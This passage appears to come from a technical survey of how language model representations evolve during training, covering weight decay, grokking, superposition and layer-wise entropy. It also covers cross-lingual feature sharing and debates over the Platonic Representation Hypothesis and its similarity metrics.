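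The hypothesis concerns three tables for the layer's output h. H contains the average product of each pair of numbers in h, like a covariance matrix without centring. G is the same table for the gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each number in h moved slightly. WWᵀ is computed from the layer's weights W. The hypothesis is that training makes these three tables proportional to one another, and likewise the three corresponding tables for the layer's input. Each side has three pairs of tables, so there are six alignments.

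The proposed cause is a balance between noise and weight decay. Late in training, when H has stopped changing on average,

0 = learning − 2γH + ηz²G

where γ is the strength of weight decay, η is the learning rate and z is the average squared length of the layer's input. The learning term is the part of the update that systematically lowers the loss. Noisy updates push the representations apart along the directions of the gradients, while weight decay pulls them together. If the weights have also settled, H must be proportional to G. Hidden states then vary most along the directions to which the loss is most sensitive.

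This alignment leads to compact representations because a direction with no effect on the loss has no gradient, so the hidden states shouldn't vary along it. If all six alignments held exactly, the variance would be equal in every direction the layer uses and zero in the rest. A layer with 2,048 dimensions that used 50 of them would have an effective rank of about 50. Li and colleagues measured hidden states whose eigenvalues have long tails, which doesn't fit this exact case.

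The alignments fail when the weights can't settle. Updates from small random batches keep varying however long training lasts, and the problem is worse in early layers, where the updates spread over more directions. With weak weight decay, some alignments may also take impractically long to form. When the alignments fail, the paper predicts looser relationships, in which the eigenvalues of one table are proportional to a power of those of another.

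All six alignments were strong in the last layers of an image classifier. For language, the researchers tested only the alignment between representations and gradients, in a six-layer transformer with 100 million weights. They measured the outputs of its attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer. This alignment was stronger than the alignments used for comparison, such as the one between the representations of different heads. The eigenvalues of H grew as the cube of those of G in the first layer, as the square in the second, and in direct proportion from the third layer on. These results support one part of the hypothesis but do not show that the transformer's representations were compact. If a model needs thousands of directions to predict text, the hypothesis implies that it will use them all.

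### Entropic forces

A later paper from the same group gives noise a different role. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, start from the fact that gradient descent takes steps of finite size, each based on a random batch. To a first approximation, it behaves like smooth descent on a modified loss:

loss + weight decay + (η/4) × average squared length of the batch gradient

They call the last term entropy because it reflects the part of each step that can't be reversed. It is neither the Shannon entropy of anything in the network nor the spectral entropy of the hidden states. Entropic forces in physics usually push a system toward higher entropy, but the force from this term pushes the network toward lower entropy as defined here, which means smaller gradients.

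Smaller gradients can lead to orderly representations because many sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, the weights a = 1 and b = 1 give the same output as a = 4 and b = 0.25, so the loss is the same for both pairs. For an input of 1 and an error of e, the squared length of the gradient is proportional to e²(a² + b²). This is 2e² for the first pair and about 16e² for the second, so the extra term, which penalises large gradients, favours the first pair.

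The squared-gradient term also removes variation that doesn't affect the output. If b is 0, the output ignores the hidden value, but the squared gradient is still e²a², which falls as a shrinks to zero. Training can therefore remove random differences left over from the starting weights, which is why Ziyin and colleagues connect the theory to separately trained models converging on one representation.

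Weight decay also favors some equivalent solutions over others, but it balances the sizes of weights in different layers, while the entropic term balances their gradients. Both favor the same solution in the example above, but they can favor different ones in larger networks.

Because the entropic term is proportional to the learning rate, lowering the learning rate should weaken the pull toward small gradients. When Ziyin and colleagues lowered it partway through training an image classifier, the gradients grew. A second reduction had little effect, which they attribute to the already low learning rate. In a small ReLU network, the gradients of different layers became more balanced as the entropic term fell, regardless of the loss. But the theory covers only networks with exact symmetries, like the trade-off between a and b, and these experiments did not involve language models.

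### Fitting first and simplifying later

In grokking, a network learns its training examples almost perfectly but fails on new ones, then much later begins to get the new ones right. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113. Multiplication has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems, and the networks trained on 20% of them.

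The researchers measured complexity by how far they could compress the weights. They rounded the weights, replaced weight matrices with lower-rank versions where that helped, and accepted the result only if the loss changed by less than a fixed amount. Then they compressed the simplified weights with an ordinary file compressor. Without the simplification, random detail left over from the start of training would make up most of the file size and hide any change in complexity.

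Complexity rose while the networks memorised the training problems and fell as they began to solve new ones. Networks trained without regularisation, which pushes weights to be simpler, also memorised the problems, but their complexity stayed high and they never generalised.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) proposes that a network can fit its training data first and simplify later because solutions that memorise the data may be easier to reach from random weights. Once the training loss is close to zero, its gradient barely changes the weights, but weight decay continues to shrink them. A rule that works for every problem needs smaller weights overall than thousands of separately stored answers, so weight decay gradually moves the network toward the rule. The paper also notes that networks can grok without explicit regularisation, so weight decay is not the only possible cause.

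DeMoss and colleagues also tracked the effective rank of the weights, which fell as the regularised networks generalised. This is unsurprising in some of their runs, because they penalised the spectral entropy of the weights. Weight decay alone also led to grokking, but they set it at 1, ten times the usual value for language models. Language models are also typically trained on each text only a few times, so they have less chance to memorise everything before they simplify.

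### Rare features and superposition

Training on language also creates pressure to spread representations out. A feature such as "this text is about beekeeping" may matter for only one token in 10,000, so ignoring it barely raises the loss. But if there are 10,000 such features, on average one matters for every token, and ignoring them all would raise the loss substantially.

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so reading one feature picks up little interference from another. The network can filter out this small interference by responding only above a threshold. Larger errors require several overlapping features to be active together, which is uncommon if each is rare. If two independent features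 are each active on one token in 10,000, both are active on about one token in 100 million.

Superposition spreads variance across directions. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions, and one common feature has a variance of 1 along the first. The effective rank is 1. Now add ten independent rare features, each with a variance of 0.05, in directions spaced evenly around the circle. They add 0.25 to the variance in each dimension, so the variances become 1.25 and 0.25, and the effective rank rises to 1.57. Effective rank therefore doesn't count features, since the hidden state now represents eleven of them.

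Some evidence suggests that rare information benefits from this spread. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) examines training data in which a few facts occur much more often than the rest. Muon spread the strength of the weights almost evenly across their directions and learned the rare facts better than Adam did. Wu and Papyan's experiments are consistent with this, since the models with the lowest loss tended to spread their token averages most evenly. Neither study measured superposition directly.

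### Predictions for a large language model

These mechanisms can operate together, and several probably affect a large language model. The table compares their main predictions with the evidence so far.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong patterns first | Effective rank falls early, then recovers as the model learns weaker patterns | Seen in Pythia and OLMo-2, though random starting weights may also contribute |
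| Weight decay | More decay lowers the rank of attention weights | Confirmed by Kobayashi and colleagues and Han and colleagues, but weak at the usual setting in a model with 1 billion weights |
| Neural collapse | Contexts with the same next token draw together, but never completely | Partial clustering in models with up to 205 million weights |
| Canonical Representation Hypothesis | Hidden states vary most where the loss is most sensitive | Found in one transformer with 100 million weights |
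| Entropic forces | A lower learning rate allows larger gradients | Found in an image classifier |
| Grokking | Weights become simpler after the model has fitted its data | Found in small transformers doing arithmetic |
| Superposition | Directions with little variance carry information the model needs | Consistent with the removal of dominant directions in six models |

None of these accounts has yet been shown to explain the whole sequence of collapse, expansion and contraction. The toy model with unequal token frequencies comes closest, and it contracts without any weight decay. Developers could test the role of weight decay by pretraining otherwise identical models with different amounts of it and tracking the effective rank of their hidden states. If the late contraction persisted with no decay, weight decay could not be its main cause. Repeating the experiment with Muon would show how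 much of the contraction depends on the optimiser.

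## Whether the change is the same across layers, subjects and languages

Researchers use "compression" to describe both how an input's representation changes through the layers of a finished model and how one layer's representations change across the checkpoints of a training run. A dip in entropy in the middle layers of a trained model doesn't show that entropy fell during training, because the untrained model might have had the same dip. Layers can also change in opposite directions during training, and so can the representations of different kinds of input.

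### Entropy from layer to layer

Other language models also show the mid-layer dip in entropy within prompts that Rizwan and colleagues found. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured this entropy without centring and found a clear dip in Pythia-410M. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion weights, the larger ones had deeper dips.

Other models behave differently. BERT, which reads a whole text at once and learns by filling in hidden words, kept high entropy at every layer. Mamba, which reads text in order but uses a running summary instead of attention, had a flatter profile than Pythia. Among five image transformers, only the one that predicts patches of an image in sequence had the dip. Skean and colleagues conclude that the dip comes from learning to predict each piece of the input from earlier ones. But Mamba also learns that way and has a flatter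 profile, so the architecture probably matters too.

Much of the dip can come from a single token. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the marker's hidden state becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in the middle layers. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose hidden states all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the effective rank is 100. If the first state becomes 100 times longer, it accounts for 10,000 of the total squared length of 10,099. The effective rank then falls to about 1.1, even though the other 99 tokens are as different from one another as before.

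If M is the squared length of the first state and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, the strongest direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total. Centring doesn't remove the effect, because the long state is also far from the average.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the long state causes the dip by removing one component's contribution to that state in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the state grows in several stages, and the dip disappeared only when they blocked every stage.

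The long state also receives most of the attention in these layers. Attending to it adds almost nothing to a token's own state, so the researchers think it lets the model stop mixing information between tokens. The dip may therefore have more to do with this pause in mixing than with simpler representations of the other tokens.

In Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, the long state and the dip appeared together at about step 1,000 and remained for the rest of training. Li and colleagues used only the last token of each passage, so this change cannot explain the three phases they found.

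### Where the best representations are

Skean and colleagues tested the hidden states of every layer on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, and the average gain ranged from 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that these layers discard noise but keep the information useful for the tasks.

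Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated these tests on larger models and found the best results between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers. But when they used intermediate layers to predict the next token, predictions kept improving up to the last layer, so the best layer depends on the task.

Rizwan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the middle layers performed poorly. In their paraphrase test, "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" should lie closer to "The building contains the parked motorcycle" than to the same sentence with "inside" changed to "outside". Failures were most common around 40% to 60% of the way through the layers, where entropy was lowest or had just begun to rise. Classification and retrieval scores were also low there but recovered in later layers. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the very last.

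Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. Rizwan and colleagues found no mid-depth drop in clustering or reranking, so an average that includes these tasks could hide a drop in the other tasks. The range from 25% to 75% is also wide enough to include good layers on either side of a weak one. But this doesn't explain why Rizwan and colleagues found the best scores so late. The two groups also mostly tested different models. Since one unusually long state can produce the entropy dip, the layer with the lowest entropy doesn't reliably show where meaning is clearest.

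### Dimension across many inputs

Other layer-by-layer studies compare whole inputs instead of the tokens within one prompt, by estimating intrinsic dimension from one hidden state per input.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured the dimension of hidden states at each layer of protein and image models, averaging the states within each input. In the protein models, dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to between 5 and 7, and rose again near the output. The layers with the lowest dimension captured biological relationships best. After they excluded close relatives, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours in these layers were distant evolutionary relatives, compared with about 40% at the last layer.

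Language models gave a different result. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion weights, using the last token of 20-token passages. In most of them, dimension peaked between layers 6 and 20 of 32. Classifiers that tested grammar and meaning were at or near their best accuracy during this peak, while information about sentence length faded. Shuffling the words kept dimension low throughout.

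Meaning was therefore clearest at low dimension in proteins and emerged at high dimension in language. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the methods may explain part of the difference. They used last tokens and trained classifiers, while Valeriani and colleagues used averages and nearest neighbours. In a preliminary test that supports this explanation, Valeriani and colleagues applied their method to Llama 2 70B and found that sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours where dimension was at a low point.

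Both groups also examined checkpoints, so their results can be compared with the changes in entropy within prompts.

| Source | Model | Measure | Change in the middle layers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia-410M | Entropy within a prompt | Falls |
| Cheng and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Dimension across texts | Rises |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2 650M (proteins) | Dimension across proteins | Falls, after a peak has formed in earlier layers |

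The two Pythia models learned from the same texts, but one measure fell and the other rose. Both results can be true because differences within texts and differences between texts can change independently. For example, the first token's long state vector lowers entropy within a prompt, but a measurement based on last tokens leaves it out.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) also found expansion across texts, with higher estimated entropy in the deeper layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The estimates used hidden states at fixed token positions in 262,144 passages. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the information in all of a layer's hidden states taken together. A single token's state can still gain information because attention brings it in from earlier tokens.

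### Training on one kind of data at the expense of another

The effect of training can also depend on the kind of input. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* provides the clearest comparison, between two versions of Qwen3-0.6B that learned to forecast time series, one randomly initialised and the other pretrained on language. The researchers measured effective rank at every layer, excluding the first position because its hidden state is unusual. The table gives approximate averages over 28 layers.

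| Starting weights | Input | Effective rank at the start | Effective rank after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Time series | 440 | 10 within 500 steps |
| Language | Time series | 50 | 27 |
| Language | Text | 165 | 25 |

With random weights, rank fell nearly uniformly across layers. The average rank on time series also fell with language weights, but only the early and late layers lost rank, while roughly layers 8 to 17 gained it. The researchers infer that the model reused its middle layers for forecasting and dropped less useful directions elsewhere.

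As its effective rank on text fell, the model became worse at predicting text and lost much of its language ability. Measured by effective rank alone, this loss might look like successful compression. A fall in rank is therefore hard to interpret without a test of performance on the same kind of input.

The result doesn't prove that a model has to lose its ability with text to forecast well. The forecasting loss did nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of language, and the researchers reused part of its vocabulary for numbers. A much smaller change to the weights also kept most of the benefit of language pretraining. The randomly initialised model needed 6.8 times as many steps to match the pretrained one when every weight could change, and 5.2 times as many when the researchers trained only small additions to the pretrained model's attention weights. Training on a mixture of text and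 time series would show whether representations of one have to lose rank when the other improves.

More compact representations of time series didn't mean better forecasting either. When the input was a sine wave, two directions held 72% to 73% of the variance in the randomly initialised model after training, but only 25% to 41% in the model first trained on language. Yet the language-trained model learned faster and made smaller errors.

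Specialised training does not always lower entropy. Skean and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math, which had further training on mathematics and worked reasoning, and found that Qwen 2.5-Math had higher entropy within prompts. They interpret this as the model keeping more context for multi-step reasoning, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the mathematics from that of the reasoning examples.

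Even a narrow change to the weights can have broad effects. Rizwan and colleagues edited individual facts in a model with a method designed to leave its other behaviour unchanged. They then tested the model on prompts about other facts. Its most likely next token changed for 57% of prompts worded similarly to the edited fact and 49% of those worded differently.

### Features shared across languages

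Languages are a good test of whether a model's representations of different material become more alike, because researchers can express the same concept in each one. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual model family. For each language and each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they found the 500 neurons whose activity best predicted that a sentence contained the concept.

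The overlap between languages grew during training. In BLOOM-560M, two languages eventually shared, on average, about a sixth of these neurons. Two random sets of 500 from the tens of thousands in the model would share only a handful. Most of the overlap developed in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

The researchers also used Spanish sentences to find neurons for a chosen concept, then activated those neurons and let the model write freely. At step 10,000, the model wrote about the concept mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English, so the neurons had apparently become less specific to Spanish. However, activating neurons found with Swahili sentences never made the model write in Swahili, so it may express shared concepts mainly in the languages that dominate its training data.

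The first layer also changed. At step 1,000, a simple classifier could identify a token's language well from any layer's hidden states, but by step 400,000 its accuracy at the first layer had dropped to 57%. Skean and colleagues found that Pythia's earliest layers changed little after the initial phase of training, but this stability may not extend to multilingual models or to other measures.

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a model uses shared representations, by replacing hidden states in 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B while the model translated a word. In one example, the model is translating "skirt" from Estonian into French, and the researchers insert averaged hidden states from prompts that translate "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. If the model then writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the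 inserted states must carry the concept in a form that works in French.

Across 256 pairs of concepts, this usually worked about as well as, or better than, asking the model to translate the inserted concept normally, even early in pretraining. It worked less well for some languages, depending partly on their share of the training data. English made up half of that data for most of training, and Estonian about 1%. Körner and colleagues also found that some apparent gains came from changes in behaviour. In normal translation, for example, the model sometimes copied the French word "coin" into English instead of translating it as "corner".

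Riemenschneider and Frank describe separate representations that gradually merge. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which matched features between checkpoints, likewise found that multilingual models combine features into ones that work across languages. Körner and colleagues, however, find shared representations early. Both accounts could be right. EuroLLM trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so its 26 checkpoints are on average about 150 billion tokens apart, and a brief language-specific stage could have ended before the first one. Hidden states might also represent a shared concept before the same individual neurons respond to it in every language.

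How sharing depends on model size is less clear. Riemenschneider and Frank propose that limited capacity forces a model to share, which suggests that small models should share more. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found the opposite in a narrow test. It used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features of which only a few are active at once, to look for features that detect hidden triggers associated with French and German. A model with 1 billion weights had no features in common for the two languages in any of 10 layers, while one with 8 billion had some in 13 of 27. But the test compared only two models on artificial triggers, and the larger one also had many features specific to one language.

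Counts of shared features also depend heavily on the method. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified only 503 language-shared features among 2 million in Llama 3.2 1B, and the most widely shared were in the early to middle layers. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the shared fraction rose steadily with depth in two Qwen models, but the pattern differed in other models. Some of its shared features responded to the punctuation at the end of an answer, so a feature can be shared across languages without representing a concept such as "earthquake".

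### Whether subjects grow together

A subject's representations can become compact whether or not they come to share directions with another subject's. Suppose a model's representations of biology texts vary evenly along ten directions, those of an equal number of law texts do the same, and both sets have the same average. Each set then has an effective rank of 10. The combined set also has an effective rank of 10 if both sets vary along the same ten directions, but 20 if the biology directions are perpendicular to the law directions.

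The time-series experiment offers some evidence that very different kinds of data can share features. The researchers looked for features that responded both to time series in the fine-tuned model and to text in the original one. One responded to volatile stretches of a series and to accounts of tropical cyclones, and another to sudden jumps in value and to measurements with unit conversions. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers selected them for responding to both kinds of input, so they don't show how common such features are.

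The evidence from pretraining is more about when representations change than about whether they become shared. Billa found similar phases on several kinds of text, as did Conklin and colleagues, but neither study measured whether the directions for different subjects increasingly overlapped. The language studies did track sharing across checkpoints, but they compared translations of the same concepts. The time-series experiment began after language pretraining had finished.

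Researchers could test whether different subjects come to share more directions in representation space by running equal numbers of biology, law and programming texts through the same pretraining checkpoints. If they did, the effective rank of the combined set would fall relative to the ranks of the separate subjects. Researchers would also need to match the texts for length and style, since a shared format could cause the same fall.

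## Whether different models come to represent things alike

The features shared across languages in the previous section were found within single models trained on all those languages together. A more ambitious claim is that separately trained models come to represent the same inputs alike, even when one learns from text and another from images. There is good evidence that their representations match on which inputs are broadly similar, but much weaker evidence that they match on fine distinctions or exact distances.

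### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph of an event and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same object, and a model that learns enough from either images or text will recover the structure behind both.

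"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three arguments that different models come to represent things alike. First, a representation has to work for every task a model learns, and fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten. Second, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, while two small models may settle on different approximations of it. This assumes that a single best representation exists, which is part of what the hypothesis needs to establish. Third, deep networks tend to favour simple solutions, which should keep a large model from using its spare capacity on a complicated solution of its own.

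Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. They consider models that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. The best such model gives each pair a similarity equal, up to a constant, to its pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If waves and sand occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is 2 bits. If every event has exactly one image and one description, images occur together as often as the matching descriptions do, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

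Real images and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore expect the information shared by two kinds of input to limit how closely models of each can agree. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

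### Two measures of agreement

To compare two models, researchers give both the same items and compare how the items relate to one another within each model. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the pairwise similarities. In its linear form, researchers centre each model's hidden states and take the dot product of every pair, which gives a table K with one row and one column per item. CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers:

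CKA = Σ K_A K_B / √(Σ K_A² × Σ K_B²)

CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional, so rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly makes no difference. For the eight animals in the opening section, CKA is 1 between the two cubes, 0 between the line sorted by size and the line sorted by habitat, and 0.58 between a cube and either line.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) ignores distances and compares only which items are close. For each item, researchers find its k nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share that both models have in common. The score is the average over all items. Suppose three models each place six items on a line:

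| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Car | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Bus | 11 | 1 | 13 |
| Rose | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Tulip | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Two models can score high on mKNN and low on CKA, or the reverse. With k = 1, every item has the same nearest neighbour in A and B, so the mKNN of A and B is 1. Their CKA is 0.25, because the animals are moved to the middle in B and the vehicles to the end. Models A and C have a CKA of 0.88, since the items are in the same order along the line in both. But the dog's nearest neighbour in C is the car, and only the cat and the tulip have the same nearest neighbour as in A, so the mKNN of A and C is 2/6, or 0.33.

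### The test on images and captions

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each pair of models, they calculated mKNN with k = 10 between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had representations more similar to one another.

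The highest agreement between vision and language models was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain. CLIP, one of the vision models that agreed most with language models, was trained on images paired with text, so its agreement did not arise independently.

### Chance agreement in larger models

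Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Two unrelated models can have a high CKA if their hidden states have many dimensions. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each item has a large dot product with itself and small ones with all the others. Both models' tables of dot products are then large along the diagonal and small elsewhere, which makes them look alike.

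For n items with random hidden states of d independent numbers, CKA is about d/(n + d), which is close to d/n when d is much smaller than n. With 1,024 items, that gives 0.11 for hidden states of 128 numbers and 0.80 for hidden states of 4,096. Trained models vary in far fewer directions than they have numbers, so their chance scores are lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average CKA after random mismatching as

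√(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)

where PR is each model's participation ratio, the measure of dimension defined earlier. With 1,024 items, two models with participation ratios of 20 would have a chance CKA of 0.02, and two with ratios of 200 would have 0.20.

The chance level of mKNN does not depend on the models' width. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of items. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

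Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the scores further. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so both effects can be mistaken for growing agreement.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this with null calibration. They randomly shuffle the items in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, so that an image no longer goes with its own caption. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a range of scores that can arise by chance, and roughly the 95th percentile becomes a threshold, τ. The calibrated score is

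(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, a small model with a raw CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30 has a calibrated score of 0.14. A larger model might have a raw score of 0.50 but a threshold of 0.45, which gives only 0.09. Its raw agreement is higher, but less of it exceeds chance.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, using the 1,024 images and captions from the original test. The table gives the correlation between agreement and the language model's capability.

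| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of hidden states remain after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. Like CKA, it depends on the whole arrangement of items. A version of CKA restricted to short distances also showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are or on their overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. The results for video and text were similar.

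The correlation drops from 0.86 to 0.45 but does not disappear, and Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself may have caused the drop. The threshold for the whole search depends largely on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that agrees best. Suppose the best pair has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.05, while another pair has a chance level of 0.35. The threshold would be about 0.35, which gives the best pair a calibrated score of 0.08 instead of the 0.37 it would have scored on its own.

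In the LLaMA family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that the correlation between CKA and model size was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it. They could predict this drop from each model's features, without knowing how well any two models agreed. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend. It therefore remains unclear whether the overall arrangements converge. The mKNN result is more reliable because mKNN has the same chance level for every pair of layers.

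### Coarse and fine neighbours

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned what the neighbours in the original test represent. Among only 1,024 images, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so both models choose whatever is roughly similar. With millions of images, a vision model might find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions naming the same make, so the two models would disagree even though both choices are sensible.

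Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections.

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Agreement remained stable as the collection grew when k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was kept at one hundredth of the collection's size. For 15 million items, this means comparing each item's 150,000 nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the items within them differently.

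mKNN should fall somewhat in a larger collection, because the ten nearest neighbours cover a shorter distance. Shi and colleagues show mathematically that the score then depends on finer differences between the models, and they attribute the drop at least partly to this change of scale. But agreement can persist at the finer scale. When Koepke and colleagues compared two language models or two vision models in the same larger collections, mKNN stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Models of the same kind of data therefore share some fine structure that vision and language models don't share with each other.

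More detailed captions only partly closed the gap. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of different lengths for ImageNet photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once the captions reached 100 to 250 words. They also ranked all the pairwise distances in each model and correlated the rankings. By this measure, agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. With CKA, which gives most weight to the strongest directions, the figure was 83% to 92%.

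The link between agreement and capability also depends on scale. With 1 million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did at k = 10,000. In the original small test, recent language models agreed less with DINOv2 than the old trend predicted from their scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The trend partly held when Koepke and colleagues measured capability by text prediction or commonsense completion. They did not pair the better language models with better vision models, so DINOv2 may have limited the agreement.

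Matching each image with exactly one caption also tends to raise scores. If a collection has a dozen images for one caption, an image's nearest neighbours may be the other images for that caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to describe something else. Koepke and colleagues found that mKNN fell as they added such alternatives, even when they counted any image or caption from the right source as a match. This drop may reflect a limit of the measure more than a difference between the models.

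### Links and distances

CKA covers the whole arrangement of items and depends on their numerical similarities, while mKNN covers only near neighbours and depends only on which items are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences with a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances.

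The comparison used each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. In model A above, the tree joins cat to dog, dog to car, car to bus, bus to rose and rose to tulip. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, it was above chance for all of the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, and it generally rose with capability. Its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968.

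You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. After putting both models on a common scale, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|ln(distance in one model / distance in the other)| / τ)

where τ is now a tolerance rather than a threshold. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1. The table shows how much agreement remained on average.

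| Tolerance | Near neighbours | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The percentages are expected to fall, because any mismatch lowers the weights as the tolerance shrinks. More importantly, the tendency for more capable models to agree better also weakened. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are linked, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

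The word "globally" may be too strong. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Models A and B above share three of five links, for a score of 0.6, but these links only join the cat to the dog, the car to the bus and the rose to the tulip. The two models have different links between those pairs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links in the pairs of models they studied were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining shared links were more numerous than expected by chance, but their number did not clearly increase with model size.

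Shi and colleagues also offer an explanation for why distances differ between models. They prove, for a small idealised model, that two common training objectives can produce distances that rank in the same order but differ in size. With enough data, a squared distance D under one objective becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) under the other, where t is a setting of the first objective. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Every item keeps its nearest neighbours, but the larger distances shrink relative to the smaller ones. Models with different distances may therefore still have learned the same relations.

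### What the three results allow

Gröger and colleagues describe the surviving agreement as local, and Koepke and colleagues describe it as coarse. These descriptions are compatible because they refer to the same neighbourhoods. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, which is local compared with the whole collection but broad enough to mix different kinds of car.

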